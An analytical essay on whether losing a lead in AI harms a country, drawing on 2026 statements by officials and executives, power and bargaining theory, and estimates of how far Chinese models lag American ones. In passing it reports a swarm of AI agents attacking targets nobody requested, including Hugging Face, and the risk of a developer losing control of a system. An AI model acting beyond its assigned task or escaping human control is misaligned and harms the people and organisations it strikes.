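# Would a country be worse off if it lost its lead in AI? Power held and power used

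## What does it mean to lead in AI, and to be worse off?

Politicians and company executives use the phrase "AI race" for the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American worry about falling behind to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. People who worry about this expect a country that falls behind to suffer. Officials, AI developers and chipmakers disagree about how much it would suffer, and they often mean different things by "behind".

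### The dispute in September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put the prediction most starkly at an event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, and if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter". The Straits Times, in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, took him to mean that even America's large defence budget would not protect it. His remarks seem to have been aimed at Americans who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods. In June he had already ranked China getting ahead as the biggest AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. His September remarks did not explain how a Chinese lead would ruin America.

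Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mostly argues for slowing down. He worries that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that safety work cannot keep up. He also points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. But he would limit the slowdown because of China. As Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, explains in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would have companies in democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

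In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei names Bessent and agrees that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. His first reason is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks (the risks that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend), which he says American companies are carefully preventing. His second is that if the projects avoided these risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

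The alignment reason applies even if China isn't hostile, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans whatever Beijing intended. But it assumes that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, and Amodei's own evidence weakens that assumption. The agents in the incident that alarmed him were American, and he acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, goes further. He thinks an uncoordinated race could become equally dangerous whoever wins it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, which relays Reuters.

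The military reason, by contrast, holds only if China is willing to use or threaten force. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei infers this willingness from the character of the Chinese government. It argues that autocracy is an internal trait, and that other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive beyond its borders. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it leaves open what a cautious government should do about a state whose intentions are uncertain and may change.

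President Donald Trump said in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins". WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* shows that he was explaining why he saw little need to check the technology, and that he wanted to preserve an American lead over China. He and Amodei share a premise but draw nearly opposite policies from it. Amodei would give up some of the lead for safety and protect the rest by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, whereas Trump would give up none of it.

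Against all three men, sceptics cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told CNN in July 2025 that it does not matter who gets there first. He did say so, but in answer to a narrower question. In the transcript (CNN, 2025), the interviewer, Fareed Zakaria, compared AI to electricity, which Edison pioneered and the Soviet Union also used. He then imagined a company choosing software for its sales staff and asked whether it would make any difference if the product were American or Chinese. "In the final analysis, I don't think it does," Huang replied, adding at once that Americans should want to be the world's best. Zakaria had raised the Chinese military a moment earlier, and Huang had answered that it would not build on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply, and that China already had plenty of computing capacity. That is a reason to let Nvidia sell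 to China, but Huang did not address what a Chinese military lead would do to anyone.

Huang has not been consistent either. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win, then issued a statement calling it "vital that America wins", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). By July 2026 he saw "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road, as Axios reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). In September 2026 he wanted the United States to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to a CBS interview quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. Both men may be sincere, but each has a commercial interest in the question. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese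 developers whose access to chips he would restrict.

The technology columnist Mike Elgan (2026) makes a fuller version of the sceptical case in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. He argues that advances spread wherever they originate, because developers release open models, rivals copy the outputs of closed ones, researchers change jobs and spies steal. If he is right, a lead is hard to keep and therefore hard to exploit. But his examples all concern American advances reaching China, so they do not show that Chinese advances would reach the United States as readily.

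China has similar fears. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, but *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in the same week the senior security official Chen Yixin warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical information infrastructure. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says each country wants to stop the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it. Most governments have never led in AI, so they are in a weaker position than either country and must decide whose lead they can accept and on what terms.

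### Kinds of lead

A statement such as "China leads in AI" has no definite meaning until someone names the capability. The quality of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, gets the most attention. A country may instead lead in computing power (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the models), cyber operations, robotics or autonomous weapons. Or it may lead in adoption, the extent to which firms, hospitals, armies and government offices use AI. Bauschard's list of a dozen entries also includes scientific discovery, manufacturing and technical education.

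One country need not hold all of those advantages. Bauschard imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while a Chinese one runs in more factories, vehicles and schools. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States already shares the Western advantage in chipmaking with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan fabricates the most advanced chips and a Dutch company builds the machines that print them, so the United States depends on two countries that have no frontier model to rival its own. The United States is far ahead in data centres, with more than ten times China's number on the estimates Bauschard cites, although a count of buildings is only a rough guide to computing power. Its lead in models is much smaller, and Chinese models often cost less to use.

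Chhabra speaks of three races: to reach the frontier, to spread one's technology around the world, and to adopt it at home. The same policy can help a country in one race and hurt it in another. Export controls on chips may protect an American lead at the frontier, but Huang complains that they also make the United States lose its position in the race to spread technology, because developers abroad will learn to build on other technology.

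Bauschard proposes that a lead matters when the difference in capability changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a China able to break into American weapons and infrastructure with cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor repair. A better score on a general test would not have that effect by itself. One would want to know whether the advantage works outside the test, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next release of models, and whether the other side has countermeasures.

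In Amodei's drone example, a state that wants to turn a superior model into superior air power still has to design the aircraft, obtain minerals and components, build factories, train units and move the equipment to where the fighting is. An AI lead might speed up each of these steps, perhaps greatly, but a lead in models is not the same as a lead in drones. From here on, a "lead" means an advantage over a rival in a named capability.

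### Three senses of "worse off"

The term "worse off" is just as vague, since it may refer to a country's living standards, its relative position or its exposure to harm.

Here, a country's living standards fall if its people have lower income, health or physical safety than they would otherwise have had, even if they are better off than in the past. Suppose that income per head is 100 in one country and 80 in its rival, and that twenty years of AI raise the figures to 150 and 200. The first country has lost its lead, but its income has risen by half. Whether losing the lead made it materially worse off depends on the income it would have had by staying in front, which nobody observes. If that figure is 170, losing the lead cost it 20. If it is 140, the country gained 10 from being overtaken, because its rival's cheap technology raised its income.

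A country's relative position is its standing compared with a rival's, and in the example it has worsened. Governments care about it partly out of pride and partly because it affects bargaining and war, where the outcome depends on how much the other side has.

Exposure to harm means a greater chance that something bad will happen, or greater damage if it does. It is the hardest of the three to see, because it can rise for years without any harm occurring. A country with a 2 per cent risk of attack each year has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without an attack, after which its citizens may well conclude that the danger was imaginary.

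A country's power, its living standards and its safety don't always go together. Switzerland has about nine million people, no nuclear weapons and no company at the frontier of AI, so it ranks far below the United States in power. But its income per head is higher than America's, and its people live several years longer. The Swiss have still spent decades building bomb shelters for nearly the whole population, because a nuclear war between other countries could kill them even if nobody meant to attack Switzerland. The Soviet Union, by contrast, matched American nuclear forces by the 1970s while its citizens remained much poorer than Americans. Switzerland's example proves that a country can be rich without being dominant, but not that the United States would be safe behind China, because Switzerland's neighbours are friendly democracies and most of them belong to an alliance under American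 protection.

### Doomsday scenarios and bounded losses

Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected loss exceed its gain. In the simplest arithmetic, an attacker who hopes to gain G and faces a probability p of losing C to retaliation holds back when p × C is greater than G. Nuclear states keep p high by maintaining a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. They usually rely on submarines hidden at sea for this. If "nothing else would matter" includes the American nuclear arsenal, then Bessent's claim implies that AI could defeat a second strike or make it irrelevant. Theorists call a superiority that large, if its holder can keep it, a decisive strategic advantage.

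Few people expect that of today's systems. The more alarming forecasts usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable humans at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. In a January 2026 essay, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* summarises, Amodei describes such power as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, with the combined ability of tens of millions of highly skilled people. Recursive self-improvement matters to these forecasts because it might turn a lead of months into a permanent one.

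A doomsday scenario is one in which a rival's lead ends in conquest, permanent subjection or mass death. In the conquest version, the rival uses AI to design weapons, find targets and break defences faster than anyone can respond, and then dictates terms. In what Amodei calls a totalitarian nightmare, a government uses AI to read the world's communications and suppress dissent before it forms, so that nobody can ever remove it. A developer hurrying to take or hold the lead might instead lose control, by building a system that it cannot restrain and that kills people of every nationality. A country that expects to fall permanently behind might also start a preventive war while it still can. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

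In a bounded loss, the rival's lead reduces a country's influence, income or allies' confidence, but the country survives and stays independent. Its firms may lose markets and engineers to the rival's firms, so its incomes may grow more slowly. It may come to depend on foreign chips or models that the supplier can withhold in a dispute. The rival may also write the rules for AI. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, democracies set the norms if America defends its advantage in computing power, and Chinese firms catch up if it does not. Cyberattacks on the country's industry may become more frequent and more successful, a danger Senator Chris Coons names in a statement Elgan quotes. *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, Sean Durns's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner answering Huang, adds disinformation and other pressure in the "grey zone" between peace and war. Allies who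 doubt that the country can still protect them may begin to accommodate its rival.

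## How can power matter if it is never used?

Some of these bounded losses could happen even if the leading country does nothing to any other country. An ally that doubts American protection may move closer to Beijing even though China has never threatened it. Sceptics who say a rival's lead harms nobody until the rival uses it have to explain such cases. Political theorists have argued about similar ones since the 1950s.

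### Having power and exercising it

Many later writers start from the definition of power that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn left where they usually go straight does have power over them. On this definition power is a relation between two parties, so a country can't own a quantity of it as it can own a quantity of coal.

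Dahl also proposed measuring A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance once his teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. But if the student knows what sort of teacher he has, and so would read the book with or without a threat, the two probabilities are equal and the measure is zero. The teacher then appears to have no power, even though he gets what he wants for much the same reason as before.

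The philosopher Peter Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of equating power with its exercise. A fire brigade that had no fires to put out last month still has the power to put them out. Steven Lukes, another leading theorist of power, later acknowledged that he had made this mistake in his own early definition, and he came to treat power as a capacity that its holder may or may not use. If he is right, a China that led in AI could have power over the countries behind it even if it never exploited its lead.

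Morriss calls the opposite mistake, equating power with the resources that produce it, the vehicle fallacy. It is like assuming that a station full of fire engines could put out fires without crews or water. Treating chip counts or benchmark scores as measures of a country's power risks the same mistake. Keith Dowding's *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) replies that reducing power to resources need not be a fallacy. Governments at least have a practical reason for doing it, because they can count a rival's data centres much more easily than they can find out what the rival could make anyone do.

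If power is a capacity, we also need to distinguish it from luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the suggestion that some people who get what they want without trying are merely lucky. A large country might be lucky because its neighbours happen to share its aims. One test is whether a neighbour would change its policy if the large country's aims changed, even if the large country said nothing. If so, the large country has power over that neighbour. This is hard to observe because governments rarely change one aim at a time.

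### Force held in reserve

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why effective power may leave few traces. He distinguishes brute force from coercion. An army that occupies a province by brute force doesn't need the inhabitants' cooperation. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which gives the victim a reason to comply. Harm already done gives no such reason, except as a sample of what may follow. Schelling therefore concludes that "the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve".

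Schelling points out that the threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, even though Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards. In 1847 the American army captured Mexico City and traded it for what the United States wanted from the war. The Americans did not have to say what they could do to the city, because the Mexicans had seen them bombard Veracruz. Anyone who judged by the damage to Copenhagen or Mexico City would underestimate the part force played in both surrenders.

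In both cases an army had already invaded. But Schelling adds that when nobody doubts who would win, the stronger country can skip the military stage and go straight to coercive bargaining, as Hitler did with Austria. A weaker country can also give way before any bargaining begins. Suppose a government uses a neighbour's AI models to run its ports and hospitals, and is drafting a tax on foreign software companies. Its officials foresee trouble with the neighbour and drop the tax. The neighbour has made no threat and may not have known about the tax, so a historian who counted threats would miss its influence.

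In Schelling's account, coercion works only if the victim knows what the stronger side wants and expects to escape harm by complying. A country that believes its rival will destroy it either way has no reason to give in. If the stronger side doesn't say what it wants, others have to guess, and they may concede the wrong thing or more than it would have asked for.

Schelling also explains that before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population, so a country that was likely to win had little to fear from the other side's power to hurt. With nuclear weapons, a country that is losing can still devastate the winner.

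### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, when both could avoid the costs by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. In a simple version of his model, two states divide something worth 100 to each of them, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs each side c. War is worth 100p - c to A on average, so A will reject any settlement that gives it less. War is worth 100(1 - p) - c to B, so B will reject any settlement that gives A more than 100p + c. Both sides prefer every division between those two limits to fighting.

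Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10 (c), and A's chance of winning is 0.6 (p). After costs, A can expect 50 from a war, so it accepts any settlement that gives it more than that. B can expect 30, so it lets A have up to 70. Now B improves its weapons, and p falls to 0.4. The range of settlements both would accept moves from 50-70 to 30-50. If they settle in the middle both times, A's share falls from 60 to 40 without a war. If they are dividing income, A is materially worse off.

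How much A loses depends on what it held at the start. If A held only 50, B has nothing to gain by threatening war, because a war would be worth no more to B than the 50 it already has. If A held 70, it must give up at least 20 and could lose 40. In every case the settlement depends on the likely result of a war that nobody fights, so a shift in military strength can matter even when the stronger state never uses its strength.

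Fearon uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. He argues that even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. The Americans fought to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could bargain with them from a position of strength. In his model, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, and this fear can lead it to start a preventive war.

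Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two pairs of states might meet them equally and only one pair might fight, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This is a serious problem for predicting wars, but it matters less for the effects of a lead in AI, because A loses the 20 in the settlement, without a war.

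### When war would cost more than the prize

Now suppose the two states have nuclear weapons and a war would do 200 of damage to each. With p at 0.6, A would accept anything above -140 and B would let A have anything up to 260. Every possible division gives A between 0 and 100, so both states prefer any division to war. If p falls to 0.4, the limits become -160 and 240, and both states still prefer any division to war.

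| Cost of war to each side | Shares for A that both prefer to war, if p = 0.6 | The same, if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 to 70 | 30 to 50 |
| 50 | 10 to 100 | 0 to 90 |
| 200 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

With these odds, the fall in p stops affecting the range once each side would lose at least 60 by going to war. This supports the sceptics' case. If China and the United States can both retaliate after any attack, a Chinese lead in military AI could improve China's chances in a conventional war without changing which settlements Washington would prefer to a nuclear war.

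The result depends on what is at stake, however, because c measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning, as Fearon notes. A nuclear war might cost a country twice what a disputed island is worth to it, but no more than its independence is worth. States therefore have less reason to give way as the demands on them grow, which gives them some protection against a rival that demands everything.

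Both sides must also expect to suffer from a war. Suppose B used AI to shield itself from retaliation, so that war would do only 10 in damage to B but still 200 to A. With p at 0.4, A would still prefer any division to war, but B would now refuse to let A have more than 50, so A's share would fall somewhere between 0 and 50. A lead that weakened A's ability to retaliate would therefore matter much more than one that only improved B's odds on the battlefield.

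If both can still retaliate, the balance of forces no longer narrows the range, and where in it they settle may depend on who moves first. In one version of Fearon's model, one state changes the situation by itself, and the other must accept the change or go to war. The first state does best by taking everything up to the other's limit. When war costs each side 10 and p is 0.4, B can push A down to 30 by moving first, while A can secure 50 if it moves first. When war costs each side 200, whoever moves first could in theory take all 100, because the other would still rather give way than fight.

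Suppose states A and B both claim an empty island. Whichever state stations soldiers there first leaves the other to decide whether to start a war over it. Better AI might help B plan a landing or notice when A is distracted, but it would not remove a garrison that A already had there.

No nuclear state has taken everything from another in this way, and one reason is that a state seldom knows what the other will put up with. The other possible explanation is therefore resolve, a state's willingness to accept losses and run risks for what it wants. A state under pressure also has options between surrender and all-out war, such as mobilising troops or sending warships, which raise the danger for both sides.

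Suppose A holds 60 and B demands 20 of it. If A gives in, it keeps 40. If A resists, B will back down unless the crisis gets out of control and becomes nuclear war. With p at 0.6, A does better by resisting as long as the chance of war is below 10 per cent. With p at 0.4, the threshold is about 9 per cent. So a large shift in the military odds hardly changes the risk A should be willing to run. If the 20 under threat were worth twice as much to A, by contrast, A could justify running nearly twice the risk. Schelling accordingly describes modern war as less a contest of strength than one of "endurance, nerve, obstinacy, and pain".

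Proving resolve is difficult, because a government that would give way has every reason to say that it won't. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German government had expected "some blustering" from Russia and took little notice. Fearon concludes that a state has to do something costly to be believed, such as moving troops or signing an alliance, and that these steps may make war more likely. How often nuclear threats have worked is disputed. But in the model, at least, a country that fell behind in AI and could still retaliate would be in more danger from its own lack of resolve than from its rival's strength.

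### Can a lead in one field buy something in another?

The calculations so far give each state a single chance of winning, as if its strength were the same in every dispute. David Baldwin rejects this assumption in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Apparently powerful countries often fail to get what they want, as the United States did in Vietnam. Baldwin suggests that such a country had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its strengths suited a different kind of dispute. He thinks this is more likely than the usual explanation, that the country had good cards and played them badly.

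The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory with the money, because money is useful in almost any market. Political power has no equivalent of money, so a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange this ability for the leadership of the developing world. Baldwin adds that a resource may even become a handicap, since nuclear weapons make it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General. He criticises a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, which combined population, territory, economic and military strength, strategy and will into one score. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35, but the Soviet Union no longer existed twelve years after Baldwin's article.

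If he is right, p has to mean the chance of winning a particular contest. A Chinese lead in cyber operations might reduce America's chances in a conflict over power grids but make no difference in a dispute over fishing rights. When Bessent claims that nothing else would matter, he treats AI like money, as if it could be used in any contest. Amodei's argument is better here because he names a contest in which the lead would count, a war fought with drones.

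Still, AI may be easier to turn into power in other fields than the resources Baldwin had in mind. He accepts that some resources are more widely useful than others, and ranks money, time and information near the top. A system that could do most cognitive work would save time and produce information in nearly every field, from weapons design to trade negotiations. His objection is therefore strong when applied to today's leads in particular models, but weaker when applied to a lead in AGI. He wants analysts to assume that a resource works only in its own field until they find evidence that it works elsewhere, which seems a reasonable starting point for AI too.

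Governments can also convert power by linking issues, for example by offering a concession on trade in return for one on territory. Fearon relies on such deals when he argues that states can divide almost anything. In 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If governments can link issues freely, a country that is strong in AI can demand concessions in another field, and Baldwin's objection is much weaker. If they can't, the objection stands, but more disputes become all-or-nothing and harder to settle peacefully. I don't see how a sceptic can claim both that states can compromise easily and that power in one field can't be used in another.

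Dependence on trade is a more exact test of whether a commercial lead confers power. Baldwin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that a country depends on a supplier to the extent that it would suffer if the trade stopped. Importing sand creates no dependence because a country can buy it elsewhere, and neither does importing caviar, because a country can do without it. Similarly, a country that could replace its Chinese models with American or open ones in a week does not depend on its Chinese suppliers. But if a country has rebuilt its hospitals around a system that only one foreign company can maintain, that company's government has power over it, even if both governments regard the arrangement as ordinary commerce.

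### Strength that a rival cannot see

In the worked example, both states knew p. If they disagree about it, they may find no settlement that both will accept. Suppose that war costs each side 10, that A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, and that B puts A's chance at 0.3. A will insist on at least 50, and B will offer at most 40. With these costs, no settlement is acceptable to both whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 0.2. If war costs 200, an acceptable settlement exists however much they disagree about p, although the states may still misjudge each other's resolve.

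Russia and Japan disagreed about their chances in a war before 1904, when Japan attacked and went on to win. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew more about how their army had improved. Fearon explains that they could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a simple announcement and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

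A lead in AI could be hard to reveal. Companies publish test scores for their models, but armies do not publish what those models can do for them. If a government demonstrates that it can shut down a rival's power grid, the rival learns which weakness to repair. The government may therefore keep the ability secret, but unused force influences only those who know about it or suspect it. So a secret lead in cyber operations may produce fewer quiet concessions than a visible lead in missiles, and more unpleasant surprises.

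Countries can also overestimate a rival. Governments make concessions based on how strong they believe a rival is, so an imaginary Chinese lead could reduce American influence as much as a real one. When American officials say that a Chinese victory in AI would be catastrophic, they could also lead people in Japan and Taiwan to overestimate the power that a lead would give China.

Even perfect information would not make every settlement safe, because a state that grows stronger may demand better terms later. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down for this reason. He also points to disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips may be another example. If the United States sold China more chips to settle a trade dispute, China might use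 them to build AI that gave it more bargaining power in the next dispute, and it could not easily make a believable promise not to.

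## How long does a lead in AI last?

A better model changes the odds in a war or a trade dispute only after a country puts it to use, and by then a rival may have trained an equally good one. Suppose that B finishes a model that can design a superior drone, and then needs 36 months to test the drone and build it in quantity. A gets an equally good model six months after B. If A also needs 36 months, B alone has the drone for six months, and it must use that time to do something A can't undo later, such as seizing territory. If A needs only 24 months, it has the drone six months before B, even though it was behind in AI the whole time.

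Hacking takes much less preparation than shipbuilding. If a model can break into a power company's network, its owner can use it as a weapon almost as soon as training ends. A six-month lead may therefore help a country a great deal in cyber operations but very little in shipbuilding.

### How far behind is China?

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Many of these estimates come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models and American companies keep most of their best models closed.

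Epoch AI, a research institute, makes the comparison on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for hacking. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields.

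| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on a general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and earlier closed ones on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |

The lowest figure comes from a lenient test. For each day in the period, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because scores are uncertain, it counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers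 tune them to the public ones, and that American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

How far behind DeepSeek's model appears to be depends heavily on the choice of tests. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. CAISI found a lag of eight months using tests that it chose before seeing any results, including some that no developer could have practised on. DeepSeek's model matched the best American one on a mathematics contest, at 96 per cent each, but scored 44 per cent against 78 on rewriting software in a different programming language, a test CAISI had kept private. CAISI belongs to the US government and so isn't a neutral party, but its method is better than letting a company choose its own tests.

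The gap looks much smaller in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and that the gap had "effectively closed". Such a percentage is hard to interpret. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage in pleasing users, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard problems that few voters pose. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". It can't be the lowest on Stanford's measure,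 which was already below that in March.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, which it planned to publish as an open model eleven days later. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios reacted with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A day earlier, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought the gap had shrunk to three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

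In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 arrived only ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out, so he seemed to have misjudged China's speed. But K3's coding scores don't prove him wrong, because a model that is good at building websites isn't necessarily good at hacking them. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 got further than any earlier open model and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes didn't convert the gap between K3 and the American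 models into months, so Amodei may still have been wrong.

Analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took K3 as a sign that American controls on chip exports had limits. But the controls may still have hurt Moonshot. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers within three days of the launch because it didn't have enough computing capacity. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead in computing power at roughly 16 to 1, while Federal Reserve figures cited by Just Security imply about 5 to 1. A country whose best model matches its rival's may therefore still be able to run far fewer copies, which matters if the copies are supposed to do the work of engineers or soldiers.

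K3 does not seem to have started a steady convergence either. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying.

### How a follower catches up

Advances spread most easily through open weights, since a country that is behind can download a better model. Elgan's examples all spread from America to China, but Chinese advances now also reach America through open models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai. Its founder says he would use Anthropic's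 if cost were no problem.

American companies can do this only while Chinese companies keep publishing their models. Giving models away helps a developer that is behind win users. Leading developers have less reason to do it, and the leading American companies mostly don't.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and it works even when the better model is closed. As Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains, the follower sends a model such as Claude millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers so that it behaves the same way. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this to American models.

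On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six China-based companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China objected the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

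If the agencies are right about this, China's position depends partly on America's. A model trained to imitate another can come close to its level, but it can't easily use imitation to go further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can save effort by adopting methods that American companies have already proved, reading published American research, and benefiting from espionage. A spy who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imperfect copy.

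The leading country can make it harder for others to catch up. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, though the American companies would also lose sales. If China took the lead, its companies could do the same, but American developers would have several times more computing power than Chinese developers have had while following, so they might catch up faster. Most other countries lack both the chips and the researchers, so they could run a copied model but would struggle to train the next one.

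### Most technologies are not races

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a short lead in AI would matter much. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post written before GPT-5, he compares AI to cars, computers and, as Zakaria did, electricity. Some of the pioneers of these technologies got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has all three.

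Alexander's main exception is the atomic bomb, even though America's monopoly on it lasted only four years. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. When America invented the stealth bomber, by contrast, its rivals had slightly worse planes. Alexander expects AI to be like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, which might "tip the balance of a badly timed war", but otherwise the country could steal the technology and catch up.

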